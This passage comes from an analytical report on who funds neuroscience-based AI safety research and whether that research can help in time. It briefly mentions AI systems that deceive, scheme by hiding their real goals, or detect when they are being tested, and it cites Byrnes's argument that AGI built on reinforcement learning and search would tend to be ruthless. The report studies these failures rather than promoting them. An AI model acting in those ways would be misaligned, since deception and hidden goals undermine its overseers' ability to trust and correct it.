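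The plan goes further than Enigma, which predicts neural activity but doesn't change it. If Tsao's team can produce a perception by writing in a pattern of neural activity, that will be much stronger evidence that the pattern matters than a good prediction would be. However, the team mostly wants to study objects, thought and the self, not cooperation. Its question about how the self acquires motivations is the closest to what safety researchers want to know.

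The division's stated purpose has also moved away from AI safety. In December 2025, Astera listed new ways of "building and steering AI systems" first among the programme's expected benefits. By November 2026, the division wanted to take consciousness "from evolved to engineered", treat brain disorders, and find out whether an AI system can be conscious. It still expected to guide the design of AI but no longer gave safety as a reason.

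### What the AI division is trying to build

George's division wants AI that learns more like people do. Astera's *Neuro-AI* lists the division's research questions, including how an agent can keep learning as its surroundings change and how it can tell which of its past actions earned a reward. A chess player who loses on move 60, for example, may have made the decisive mistake on move 20, but the result doesn't show which move it was.

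The division also works on planning and world models, which predict how the surroundings will respond to an action. Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla, another former DeepMind researcher, leads the work on world models with several levels of hidden variables. A robot with such a model might plan a journey as "walk to the station, take the train" and work out each footstep only as needed.

At Vicarious, a company he co-founded and Alphabet later bought, George built a brain-inspired system that could read CAPTCHAs, the distorted text that websites use to keep out bots, after learning from few examples. This is evidence that ideas from the brain can make AI more efficient on a narrow task, but not much evidence about whether they make it safer.

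By late November 2026, neither division had an experimental result to show from the new programmes. The latest items on the neuroscience division's page were an essay and three announcements. This isn't surprising for teams less than a year old, but Astera has run an AGI programme called Obelisk since 2020, and its announcement of Tsao's appointment described Obelisk's hypothesis but no findings. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (Van de Maele, Verbelen and colleagues, 2026), which George co-authored, studies schemas, abstract patterns that a learner can reuse in new situations. This is close to what he wants to do at Astera, but the paper appeared a month before Astera announced his move, so it isn't a product of the new money.

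### The safety argument

McCaleb starts from two weaknesses of current AI. Nobody can reliably explain why a large model makes a particular decision, so its failures are hard to predict. There is also no known way to build a system whose goals stay in line with human values in circumstances its training didn't cover. These points are the best-supported part of his argument, and few AI safety researchers would dispute them.

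His claims about what current AI can't do are going out of date faster. In February he wrote that it can't handle long-range planning and doesn't generalize robustly to unfamiliar situations. ARC-AGI-3 tests both by requiring an AI system to explore an unfamiliar environment, infer the goal and plan without written instructions. In September, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (no relation to Astera) scored 62.7% on it with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. Keeping track of a task in this way isn't the lasting learning that George is after, so part of the gap remains. But the AI division measures its progress on tasks where people do much better than the best AI, and such tasks are getting harder to find.

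The argument depends on two claims for which McCaleb cites no experiment. He expects systems based on biological principles to be "more naturally aligned with how humans think and perceive", and he told Forbes there is "a better chance we can understand" an AI system that works more like the brain. Neuroscientists still can't explain most of what the brain does, and even Enigma's model of one part of the mouse brain is hard to interpret.

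The word "aligned" also has two meanings here, thinking like people and having safe goals. A system could see objects and form concepts as people do and still pursue goals people would hate. To get from similar thinking to safe goals, Astera would need the mechanisms of cooperation that Amaranth hopes to find, but Astera doesn't list them among its AI division's questions.

McCaleb then argues that companies put too much into transformers, so philanthropists should pay for alternatives and publish what they learn. He is right about where most of the money goes, but alternatives do get funded. AMI, the company of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, raised $1 billion to develop world models, according to the same Forbes article. There is little money, though, for such work that doesn't have to lead to a product. George says that Astera's researchers, unlike start-ups, don't have to worry about the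 next round of fundraising and the demonstration that will win it.

### The safety researchers Astera supports

Astera also funds work aimed mainly at safety. *AI Safety*, published by Astera, describes Simplex, a team developing a theory of how networks organize information internally, as Astera's largest such effort. Astera's announcements give no separate budget for Simplex.

Simplex's approach builds on experiments that Adam Shai, now its co-leader, and his colleagues reported in 2024. They trained transformers on sequences produced by processes with hidden states. Suppose a process has three states, A, B and C. An observer who sees only the output can't be sure which state the process is in, but can give each one a probability, and the three must add up to 1. Every possible belief is therefore a point in a triangle. Certainty about A is one corner, an even split between A and B is the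 midpoint of a side, and complete uncertainty is the centre. With more states, the triangle becomes a shape with more corners, called a simplex. The researchers found such shapes in the networks' internal activity.

If this carries over to large models, engineers might be able to read what a model believes about its situation, such as whether someone is testing it. But *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that ordinary language has no list of correct hidden states, so researchers can't yet confirm that a shape they find in a model trained on it represents a belief.

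Simplex works on transformers, which McCaleb and George doubt will lead to AGI. It is only beginning to connect its findings to neuroscience, but its tools could be useful even if Astera's own AI never works.

Steven Byrnes, who wants to reverse-engineer the brain's social drives, is one of three current fellows in Astera's *Foundation*. Astera typically supports its fellows for several years and lets them choose their own projects. In *My AGI safety research*, a review of his work in 2025, Byrnes thanks McCaleb and Astera for supporting him since August 2022.

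According to the review, by the start of 2025 Byrnes had a sketch of how drives such as compassion and norm-following might work in the brain. He felt that more neuroscience would bring diminishing returns, so he turned to the problem of using what he knew to make an AI system safe, which he found much harder. He had two general plans but thought both had severe problems that might be impossible to solve. He also didn't yet know what would happen if someone built an AGI with something like human social instincts. More brain data might help him later, but he said a lack of it wasn't what held him up.

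### Building AGI and publishing how

Astera wants to develop a new kind of AI and publish how it works, whereas funders of safety research usually pay people to study or control AI that someone else is building. If Astera's design proved more capable but no safer, other developers could copy what makes it capable and ignore the rest.

Byrnes, an Astera fellow, has warned sharply about this kind of research. In *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)*, Byrnes (2026) argues that an AGI would tend to be ruthless if it chose its actions by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), search and planning, or both. Such a system looks for the actions that score best, which may be ones its designers would never have allowed. He mostly exempts today's language models because he thinks they get their abilities mainly from imitating human text.

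The AI division's questions about rewards, world models and planning describe much the same kind of system. Byrnes's *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* adds continual learning, which George also wants to achieve, to the sources of unsolved alignment problems. Byrnes also expects that once researchers understand the brain's learning algorithm, they will easily build impressive and profitable systems with it, as long as those systems are weak enough to control. That would give companies a strong reason to use Astera's published results before anyone had solved the safety problem.

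Astera argues that some paths to advanced AI are probably safer than others, and that someone has to find out which. It says that if it discovered that a brain-like approach was much more or less dangerous than the alternatives, it could change the direction of the whole field. It also says that it continually assesses potential harms and weighs the consequences before releasing code or publishing results.

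This is a reasonable answer if Astera can learn that a design is dangerous before it has shown others how to build it. But a team often has to get a system working before it can test how the system behaves, so Astera could easily share the design before discovering the danger. Astera's promise of caution is also in tension with its promise of openness. It says on its foundation page that "everything we fund is released openly", and its neuroscience division promises in *Neuro* to share its data, code, methods and technology. Astera hasn't said on its safety page who would decide to hold something back, or what would justify it. A written rule, with an outside reviewer such as one of Byrnes's critics or allies in AI safety, would take almost no effort and make the promise of caution more credible.

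McCaleb takes the danger of AI seriously. Astera's *Neuro & AGI* warns of "a real risk" that AI could destroy what humans care about. But it predicts that even in the best case, humans "will need to change to remain relevant" within a few decades, and its stated goal is to help them do so. Most AI safety researchers would rather first make sure people stay in control of AI, and a donor who shares that priority can't assume Astera's billion dollars will support it.

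The approach may also not work well enough to be either useful or dangerous. In 2019 the computer scientist Rich Sutton wrote that the "bitter lesson" of AI research is that simple, general methods with enough computing power and data beat hand-crafted designs. According to Asterisk, many AI researchers had accepted this by about 2020, even though DeepMind's 2013 Atari-playing system was partly based on ideas from neuroscience. Sam Altman told Forbes that he expects AGI to need many medium-sized breakthroughs rather than one sweeping new one. Altman's company depends on transformers, so he has an obvious interest in the answer, but the record since 2020 mostly supports him.

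### Flourish

Commercial investors are also backing neuroscience-based AI, though they talk less about safety. In June 2026, Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026) reported that Flourish, a start-up that reverse-engineers real neurons, had raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Its investors include Jeff Bezos, Lux Capital, Catalio Capital and GV, Alphabet's venture capital arm. If Astera spread its AI pledge evenly, it would take about five years to spend $500 million.

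Flourish's main selling point is its promise of AI that needs about as much power as a laptop instead of a rack of servers. Astera also points to the brain's low power use. But Flourish has investors who will expect a product, so it has more reason than Astera to keep its best ideas private.

Low power use would cut costs and pollution, but it could make dangerous AI harder to control. Governments can track large data centres and could require controls in the chips inside them, but neither measure would help much against a powerful system that ran on a laptop. Secrecy would slow the spread of such a system for a while. If Astera's policy of openness applied to an equally efficient design, the design would be available to everyone at once.

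## The Foresight Institute and general AI safety funders

The Foresight Institute, an American nonprofit founded in 1986 to promote nanotechnology, has far less money than Astera, and most of its grants are for $100,000 or less. But it is one of the few AI safety funders that have explicitly asked for neuroscience research. Larger funders, such as the UK AI Security Institute and Coefficient Giving, appear to spend nearly all their safety money on other approaches.

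### Small grants for neurotechnology

The Foresight Institute has given AI safety grants since August 2023. Its donor page, *Fund the science and technology of the future*, puts the total at $2 million to $5 million a year, in grants of $10,000 to $100,000. That money also covers computer security, longevity, nanotechnology and space. Its 2025 call, *Neurotechnology for Safe AI Grant*, gives higher figures of $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year, with some grants above $300,000. The higher total probably covers other fields too.

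Foresight doesn't publish how much of its funding goes to neuroscience. When it announced the grants, they covered three areas: neurotechnology, security, and the study of worlds with several competing AI systems. By autumn 2026 there were seven areas, and only one neuroscience area remained. If Foresight split its money evenly between areas, neuroscience would have received between $0.3 million and $1.7 million a year.

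The 2025 call covered four kinds of work:

- brain-computer interfaces that let people work with AI systems and supervise them
- "lo-fi" emulations, which imitate how a person or animal behaves without copying every neuron
- brain-aligned models, meaning AI systems fine-tuned on brain scans, scalp recordings and behaviour
- designs borrowed from the brain, including separate modules for functions such as empathy, and neuroscience methods for interpretability

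Most of these appear in the 2024 NeuroAI safety roadmap, which lists interfaces among the tools for collecting brain data. Foresight also wants interfaces to give people more control over AI.

### What the grants paid for

Foresight most often highlights a project by Ed Boyden of MIT and Konrad Kording of the University of Pennsylvania, which aims to simulate the whole brain of the worm *C. elegans*. The worm has only about 300 neurons. To simulate them, the researchers need each neuron's input-output function, the rule that links the signals it receives to the signal it sends. Foresight describes a plan to activate and measure every neuron, with one group speeding up electrical recordings, another collecting molecular data and a third building the models.

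This work would supply the connection strengths that E11 Bio's wiring maps lack. Foresight gave a seed grant for a much larger project. The link to safety is indirect, though, because the methods would have to work in much bigger brains, and researchers can learn little about human cooperation from a worm.

A second project works directly on AI models. Marc Carauleanu's team at the technology company AE Studio studies "self-other overlap". A model has high overlap if its internal activity is similar when it reasons about itself and when it reasons about someone else. The team hypothesizes that training a model to have more overlap will make it less likely to deceive people. Carauleanu writes in *Self-Other Overlap* that the idea came largely from research on the neuroscience of empathy and altruism.

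This is a good fit for a small grant because it needs no new brain recordings and the team can test it on existing language models. But a useful assistant has to distinguish the information it has from what its user knows, so the team would need to reduce deception without blurring that distinction.

A third project takes the lo-fi route to emulation. It aims to model an animal's behaviour so precisely that a judge can't tell the copy from the original, a kind of Turing test. The roadmap sets a similar standard for its virtual animals. But a model can pass by imitating what the animal does in familiar situations, and the safety argument depends on what the copy would do in unfamiliar ones. Foresight seems aware of this problem, since it also asked for better predictions of behaviour outside a model's training conditions.

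Two more grants went to imaging. One team is developing silicon nanoparticles that would make living brain tissue scatter less light, so that microscopes could image deeper into it. The other proposes to expand brain tissue, as E11 does, but to image it with X-rays, which it thinks could be fast enough for a human brain. Neither project would reduce the cost of proofreading, which is larger than the cost of imaging.

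Foresight mostly describes what these projects plan to do and doesn't report results. It also paid for a survey to assess whether brain-computer interfaces could help people oversee AI in real time within five years, and for a report on human-scale brain emulation intended to attract talent and money to the field. Maximilian Schons is a Foresight grantee, so the grant for the report may have supported the research behind *Building Brains on a Computer*. Schons finished his year of research less sure that emulation would make AI safer.

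### Emulated people and assisted people

In its launch announcement, Foresight originally hoped that faster progress on brain emulation could lead to "a re-ordering of technology arrival". It thought an AGI with the wrong goals might be less dangerous if emulated minds with human values existed before AGI or arrived alongside it. This is why Foresight prefers lo-fi methods to expensive long-term projects, although people dispute whether anyone can change the order in which technologies arrive.

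Foresight says less about what the emulated people would do. Its *AI-first science*, part of the autumn 2026 call, suggests that they could integrate with AGI or compete against it. An emulation that integrates with an AGI by checking its work, for example, only has to be trustworthy and competent. One that competes has to keep up with a system that may run faster and improve more easily, and the pressure to keep up could lead its owners to alter the human traits that made it safe.

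The second part of the theory concerns living people. Foresight expects a growing gap between human and machine intelligence and hopes interfaces will narrow it enough for people to stay in control. An interface could certainly help someone stop a machine faster, but it is less clear that it would help them decide when to stop it. A person who can't follow an AI system's plan on a screen would probably not understand it better through an implant, unless the implant also improved their thinking, which is far beyond present devices.

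### What the 2026 calls still offered

Foresight had begun to narrow its neuroscience funding by the third quarter of 2025. A notice on that year's call said, without giving a reason, that the programme was changing focus and would fund only "a small number of exceptional projects" in the round.

The Foresight Institute then moved its grants into two "nodes", shared workspaces in San Francisco and Berlin with their own computers. *AI for Safety and Science Nodes in Berlin and the Bay Area*, the first call for the nodes, still covered topics from brain-computer interfaces to whole-brain emulation. Foresight said neurotechnology mattered to it because of its potential to improve "humanity's defensive position as AI advances".

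The autumn call, which closed on 31 October 2026, still included emulation but didn't list interfaces or brain-aligned models. Its suggested projects include better brain preservation, cheaper connectomics and tests of lo-fi emulation. Typical grants are $30,000 to $100,000. Reviews take about three months, so the winners will probably hear in early 2027.

Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* gives priority to projects that use AI as their main tool and to people who will work at a node in person. It considers requests for money alone only in exceptional cases. A programmer who models existing recordings could easily move to Berlin for a while, but a neuroscientist who keeps mice or needs a particular microscope could not.

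Foresight also wants measurable progress within one to three years, because it thinks AGI may come soon. Few emulation projects could produce more than a better tool in that time. Grantees must publish their code and data. Foresight's reasons for funding emulation now include medicine, longer lives and space travel as well as safer AI. Safety used to be the main aim of its neuroscience grants and is now one of several, though reducing AI risk is still a selection criterion.

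### The Alignment Project

The UK government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, one of the largest open competitions for AI alignment research. It started in July 2025 with about £15 million from governments, companies and charities. One of the backers was ARIA, which separately funds Safeguarded AI. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* put the total at £27 million in February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. More than 800 teams applied and 60 won. If the awards use the whole sum, they average £450,000, more than four and a half times a typical Foresight grant.

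The institute lists cognitive science among the winners' fields, along with mathematics, learning theory and economics, but its announcement doesn't give the number of winners in each.

Public descriptions of six individual awards show no sign of neuroscience. The institute's three examples are an AI system designed to have few goals of its own, an economists' study of incentives, and a more predictable way to train networks. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes a mathematical project by Ben Van Roy. Toulouse School of Economics' *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026) reports an award for work on trust between people and AI. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* describes a study of whether models can detect when they are being tested.

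Six of the 60 awards are a small, non-random sample. Even if ten of the 60 drew on neuroscience, a random sample of six would include none of them about a third of the time. Still, the six awards make it unlikely that neuroscience accounts for half of the total.

The institute's interest in cognitive science is also quite different from Amaranth's interest in neuroscience. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cognitive Science*, part of the project's research agenda, is mostly about the people who judge an AI system's answers during training. For example, a judge who can't tell whether a long piece of code works may reward code that merely looks right. The institute suggests giving more weight to judges who are confident, letting them discuss an answer before they rate it, or having one copy of a model point out flaws in another's argument.

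Researchers can test these ideas with volunteers and a computer, without brain recordings, and the results could improve the training of existing models. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue for this kind of work in *AI alignment is a human problem*. They say that human judgement enters every stage of alignment training, from choosing the data to overseeing the finished system, but few people have studied how reliable it is. The weaknesses they list include bias, limited attention and the difficulty of checking work that needs more expertise than the judge has.

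Brain-based proposals might have qualified under interpretability, which is another of the project's priorities according to Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project*. A team could have proposed using neuroscience methods to study artificial networks. One of the project's advisers, the New York University psychologist and neuroscientist Marcelo Mattar, co-wrote the 2024 roadmap. He told the UK AI Security Institute that cognitive science offers "essential insights into human intelligence" that can guide the development of aligned AI. The project's choices therefore can't be explained by its advisers being unaware of the idea.

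In February, the UK AI Security Institute planned to open a second funding round in the summer, but it later said in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely. The institute still expects to offer other academic grants.

### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, known until recently as Open Philanthropy, is a leading private funder of AI safety. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) described a plan to spend about $40 million in five months and listed 21 research areas, none of them about neuroscience. Most concern large language models, including finding inputs that make them misbehave, catching them when they fake good behaviour, and reading their internal activity.

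Open Philanthropy said the list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and was not a ranking of the most important research. Neuroscience proposals are hard to judge without specialist knowledge, so this bias would count against them even if nobody at the foundation thought they were a bad idea.

Open Philanthropy was willing to fund some work outside the 21 areas. The nearest headings for a brain-based proposal were new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence and more transparent AI designs, but it said it would set a high bar for both and advised applicants to choose other areas if they could. It also wanted moonshot proposals to explain how they would deal with scheming, in which an AI system hides its real goals. That would be hard to do in a plan to map the reward circuits of voles.

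At the end of the call, Open Philanthropy pointed applicants to other funders, including Foresight. Foresight is a sensible option for a neuroscientist, but its entire yearly budget for AI safety grants is at most about an eighth of the call's $40 million.

An earlier round was no easier for neuroscientists to enter. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) records $16.6 million for projects on subjects including interpretability, forecasting risks and improving human feedback. As the title suggests, applicants had to work with deep learning systems.

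These calls show what the foundation was looking for, but it may have made other grants. Open Philanthropy has also funded neuroscience outside these calls. It is among Convergent Research's donors, and Boyden's laboratory lists it as a funder in the PRISM paper. Neither source identifies the money as funding for AI safety.

### EA Funds and Schmidt Sciences

EA Funds, which pools donations from supporters of effective altruism, has made much smaller grants to a wider range of people. From 2017 until EA Funds announced its closure in 2026, its Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000 each. At least one supported research close to neuroscience-based AI safety. Before his work on self-other overlap, Carauleanu received money from the fund and the Center for AI Safety to study what cognitive science could offer AI alignment.

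The successor, the Transformative AI Fund, is starting with about $1 million and seeking more. It will mainly support technical AI safety and AI governance, usually with grants below $150,000. It doesn't mention neuroscience, but it accepts proposals from anyone and hopes to find projects that "nobody thought to ask for", so a NeuroAI safety researcher with a cheap experiment would have a reasonable case. The fund expects most of its grants to achieve little and a few to achieve a great deal, an approach that suits a field as speculative as NeuroAI safety.

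Schmidt Sciences, which also backs the Alignment Project, supports a researcher whose work is more directly tied to neuroscience. Schmidt Sciences' *Anna Leshinskaya* describes a grantee in its Science of Trustworthy AI programme who trained in cognitive psychology and works on human cognitive neuroscience. She studies how both brains and artificial networks learn concepts. The philosopher Seth Lazar is supporting her on the project. Her grant suggests that a neuroscientist can win general AI safety funding by working on AI itself, though her background doesn't mean that the grant pays for brain recordings.

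### $160 million for one organization

In 2026 Coefficient Giving made a grant much larger than either of its two calls. The nonprofit Resolution will get $108 million, plus another $52 million if it hires well enough and needs the computing power, according to its post *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation.

Resolution works on alignment theory and rigorous experiments to accompany it. It argues that AI systems can now make real progress on theoretical problems, so a team with enough computing power could speed up the research by automating part of it. It also thinks superintelligence might arrive within a few years and that safety research has to keep pace. Both arguments favour research done on a computer over experiments on living animals.

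The table compares the grant with the other funds. Only Foresight asked for neuroscience by name.

| Funder | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight Institute | $2 million to $5 million a year | AI safety grants in all fields, neuroscience included |
| EA Funds | Just under $35 million, 2017 to 2026 | More than 820 grants by the Long-Term Future Fund |
| UK AI Security Institute | £27 million (about $36 million) | The Alignment Project's first 60 awards |
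| Open Philanthropy | About $40 million planned in 2025 | 21 areas, mostly about language models |
| Coefficient Giving | Up to $160 million | Resolution |

The pound figure uses the exchange rate in Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

The Resolution grant is at least 32 times what Foresight gives in a year across all its AI safety fields, and slightly more than the $150 million that Marblestone and Payne asked Congress to provide for mapping the brains of five mammals. Coefficient Giving could therefore afford a project of that size.

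In 2025 and 2026, the Alignment Project, the 2025 call and the Resolution grant added up to about $236 million. Foresight's neuroscience grants probably came to between $0.6 million and $3.4 million over the same two years, so neuroscience's share would be roughly 1% or less. Without Resolution, which is one exceptional grant, it would be between 1% and 4%. Any unidentified neuroscience awards among the Alignment Project's 60 would raise these figures. Five of average size would be worth about $3 million, which could double the neuroscience total or more.

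Amaranth's $30 million for Enigma is several times larger than all of this funding combined, even on the generous assumptions. NeuroAI safety research therefore depends mainly on donors who were also interested in the brain for other reasons, and researchers who lose their support can't expect general AI safety funders to replace it.

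## Whether the results can come in time and make AI safer

Most of the money for neuroscience-based AI safety pays for instruments and datasets that take years to produce results, while AI companies release stronger models every few months. For this spending to make AI safer, the results have to arrive before developers need them, apply to the systems developers build, and improve safety more than capabilities.

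### How fast brain recording and AI are growing

For the 2024 roadmap, Mineault and colleagues estimated how quickly brain recording was improving. They used a language model to search 44,000 neuroscience abstracts and combined the most useful papers with earlier databases, for a total of 151 papers. Since 1990, the number of neurons that researchers can record at once has doubled every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging. The roadmap gives a doubling time of 6 to 10 months for the computing power used in AI.

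A quantity that doubles every *d* years grows by a factor of 2<sup>t/d</sup> in *t* years. Over the roadmap's seven-year horizon, electrode recording would grow by a factor of 2<sup>7/5.2</sup>, or about 2.5. The table uses the same formula for the other doubling times. The two-year column shows growth since the roadmap came out, assuming the trends held.

| What grows | Doubling time | Growth in 2 years | Growth in 7 years |
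|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded with electrodes | 5.2 years | 1.3-fold | 2.5-fold |
| The same, at the roadmap's target pace | 2 years | 2-fold | 11-fold |
| Neurons recorded with imaging | 1.6 years | 2.4-fold | 21-fold |
| AI computing power, slower estimate | 10 months | 5-fold | 340-fold |
| AI computing power, faster estimate | 6 months | 16-fold | 16,000-fold |

If the target were met, electrode recording would grow more than four times as much over seven years as it would at the old pace. Computing power would still grow at least 30 times as much as electrode recording. Imaging is already growing faster than the target, but it tracks the timing of neural signals less precisely than electrodes do and has trouble reaching the deep reward circuits.

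These ratios overstate the problem for some projects, because neuroscientists only need enough data for a particular purpose before a deadline, whether or not they keep up with computing power. Suppose a team can record 10,000 neurons at once. Seven years later it could record about 25,000 at the old pace, or 113,000 at the target pace. Even the larger number is under 0.2% of the 70 million neurons in a mouse brain, so anyone who wants to simulate a whole brain from recordings has a serious problem at either pace. But a study of one small circuit in the hypothalamus might need only a few thousand neurons, which researchers can already record.

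More recordings don't guarantee understanding either. A typical digital twin of a visual area has a shared core, which turns an image into features, and a separate readout for each neuron, which weighs those features to predict the neuron's activity. In the roadmap's simulations, more data improved the readouts, but if the core lacked some of the right features, the predictions stayed imperfect no matter how long the recording was. The roadmap also cites a well-known estimate by the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field that researchers didn't know what 85% of the primary visual cortex was doing. That area is one of the best understood in the brain, and researchers have studied it for more than 70 years.

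### The pace of AI in 2026

AI is now improving faster than growth in computing power alone would suggest. The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks at the AI company Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI helping with the research.

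The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a main estimate of 1.9 for this speed-up, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion. The estimate also applies to tasks with clear instructions and answers, which AI systems tend to do best.

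Other evidence points in the same direction, though. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report METR's tests of public models and warn that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that Anthropic publicly put its research speed-up at less than twofold in August, while METR calculated a 1.97-fold speed-up from one indicator in the private version of the same report.

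About five of the roadmap's seven years remain. If AI keeps advancing at twice its earlier rate, those five years will bring as much progress as ten years did before, or as much as seven if the rate is only 1.4 times the earlier one. E11 Bio's complete map of the mouse brain would arrive near the end of those five years even if the organization now keeps to its planned growth rate, and researchers would then have to work out what the map means for AI.

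Some people expect much less time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, less than a year away. This extrapolates a lot from one company's results on well-specified tasks, and he accepts that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Timing is a problem for donors even if his forecast is wrong, because the three years that Amaranth assumed in its 2025 call for ideas would end in 2028, before most of the large projects could finish.

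### What could give neuroscience more time

AI speeds up neuroscience too. Jain and Lichtman (2026) expect AI to drive much of the progress in their field, connectomics. They want it to help build predictive models of neural circuits and decide what "understanding" a brain should mean. Google's PATHFINDER has already greatly reduced the human work of proofreading.

How much time AI saves depends on how much of a project is analysis. If a project needs three years of recording and three years of analysis, making the analysis ten times faster shortens the project from six years to 3.3. Making it a thousand times faster still leaves about three years, because the animals have to grow up, learn tasks and behave while someone records them. AI will probably also help more with well-specified kinds of analysis, since AI systems have improved fastest at tasks of that kind. Tracing neurons is one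 such task, because people can check whether software has traced a neuron correctly, while working out why a vole stays with its mate is much less well specified.

This gives donors a reason to pay for slow recordings early. If AI systems can soon analyse almost any dataset quickly, the shortage will be of data that only living animals can provide, and a team that starts recording in 2027 will have that data sooner than one that waits for better analysis. The argument is strongest for recordings that researchers are fairly sure they will need, such as activity in social and reward circuits. It is a poor reason to record everything, since no one knows which of the other data will matter.

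Some of the research doesn't need new brain recordings. Mineault and his co-authors suggest adapting two kinds of methods to artificial networks: dynamical systems analysis, which studies how a network's activity changes over time, and techniques for analysing wiring maps. They also suggest designing networks with separate modules or fewer connections to make them easier to inspect. A small team could get results from this work in months. Large open archives of brain recordings could support other projects, such as comparing human and machine representations. But although these cheap projects might finish in time, that doesn't help justify a brain-mapping organization that costs tens of millions of dollars.

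AI progress might also slow down. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down in September 2026. A pause of a few months would make little difference to a project that needs five more years, so only a long slowdown would help neuroscience. That would probably require governments or most of the leading companies to agree.

AI progress could instead slow because current methods stop working so well. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Zador and his co-authors say their research will be needed whether the present approach levels off in three years or in fifteen. If it did level off, neuroscientists would have more time, but AI companies would start looking for new ideas. Companies would therefore most want to use brain research to make AI more capable in the same situation where that research was most likely to arrive in time.

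### Whether brain research would do more for capabilities

The roadmap favors approaches that improve safety "while not drastically increasing capability". It acknowledges that past NeuroAI work has mostly aimed at capabilities, and it describes work that adds safety without much capability as a promising niche.

They don't say how to measure a drastic increase, and safety and capabilities are hard to separate even in the roadmap's own categories. One example is compositional representation, the ability to understand a new thing as a combination of familiar parts. A system with this ability could recognize a pink elephant without having seen one. The roadmap lists this ability under robustness but also among the capabilities that NeuroAI has traditionally pursued. Both descriptions are fair, because a robot that copes with unfamiliar objects is less likely to hurt someone by accident and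 is also a better product.

In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), Steven Byrnes proposes a more useful way to choose, which is to ask whether speeding up a given technology would make the arrival of superhuman AGI more or less likely to go well. (An "x-risk", or existential risk, is a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future.) His answer depends on which part of the brain the technology helps researchers understand. He wants them to understand the innate drives first, and hopes they will reverse-engineer the cortex, which does much of the brain's learning, "later rather than sooner".

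The order matters because someone who understood how the cortex learns could build a powerful learning system and give it any goal. Understanding the drives behind compassion would help somewhat with giving a system better goals, but it wouldn't be enough to make the system intelligent. If researchers understood the cortex first, companies could build a brain-like AGI without a good idea of what goals to give it.

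Byrnes thinks connectomics would help bring about the better order. According to an Alignment Forum review of the post, he argues that wiring maps should reveal a good deal about the brain's reward and motivation system and much less about its learning algorithms. His argument implies that the maps are safer to publish than many other kinds of brain data because they lack learning rules, which neuroscientists regard as a shortcoming. It also implies that studying how synapses change in a living animal, as Meridial plans to do, is riskier in the cortex than in the reward circuits.

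Marblestone and Payne rely on a similar argument when they complain that existing maps leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour. But Marblestone himself suspects that the brain's reward functions explain much of its ability to learn from little data, in which case a map of them would also help capabilities. A whole-brain map also includes the cortex, and once the map is public, the funder can't decide whether people study the cortex or the deep structures. AI systems may soon be able to study both at once.

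Mapping the hypothalamus and brainstem first would reduce the second problem. But many neuroscientists most want to map the cortex, and safety-minded donors don't control enough of the money to decide what the field maps first. Astera plans to study the brain's representations and build AGI at the same time, which is not the order Byrnes prefers.

### Could brain emulation come before AGI?

Brain emulation is the most ambitious attempt to change the order in which technologies arrive. Byrnes considers it desirable because people would have a fair idea of what they were getting. The Alignment Forum review suggests that emulated people could do safety research, or do the work that companies would otherwise want AGI for, which would make a ban on AGI easier to enforce. Researchers might also turn a modified emulation into a superintelligence with human values. The reviewer adds that an AI system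 could study an emulation to learn what humans value.

All of these need the emulation to come early enough, which Byrnes has traditionally thought unrealistic. To copy a brain well enough to run it, researchers would probably have to learn how brains work in general, and they could use that knowledge to build an AGI that wasn't a copy of anyone. They would probably finish the AGI first, because it wouldn't need to reproduce a particular person's memories and character.

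*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the worry further. Its author is most concerned about work that uncovers the brain's learning algorithm, but says connectomics might be an exception. The author also suggests that a partial emulation might be useful and fairly easy to make if it copied the brain's electrical activity but couldn't learn. It might answer questions or judge a situation as the person it was copied from would, but it couldn't carry out a long research project. The author isn't a neuroscientist and describes these opinions as recent, so the essay is more useful for describing the risk than for estimating its size.

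The case for emulation has also weakened since Byrnes wrote in 2023. Even optimistic estimates for a human connectome involve years of imaging and at least $10 billion, and an emulation needs more than a connectome. Meanwhile, AI companies have improved language models very rapidly. Emulation before AGI now looks possible only if AI progress stops for a long time or if a much cruder copy of the brain is good enough.

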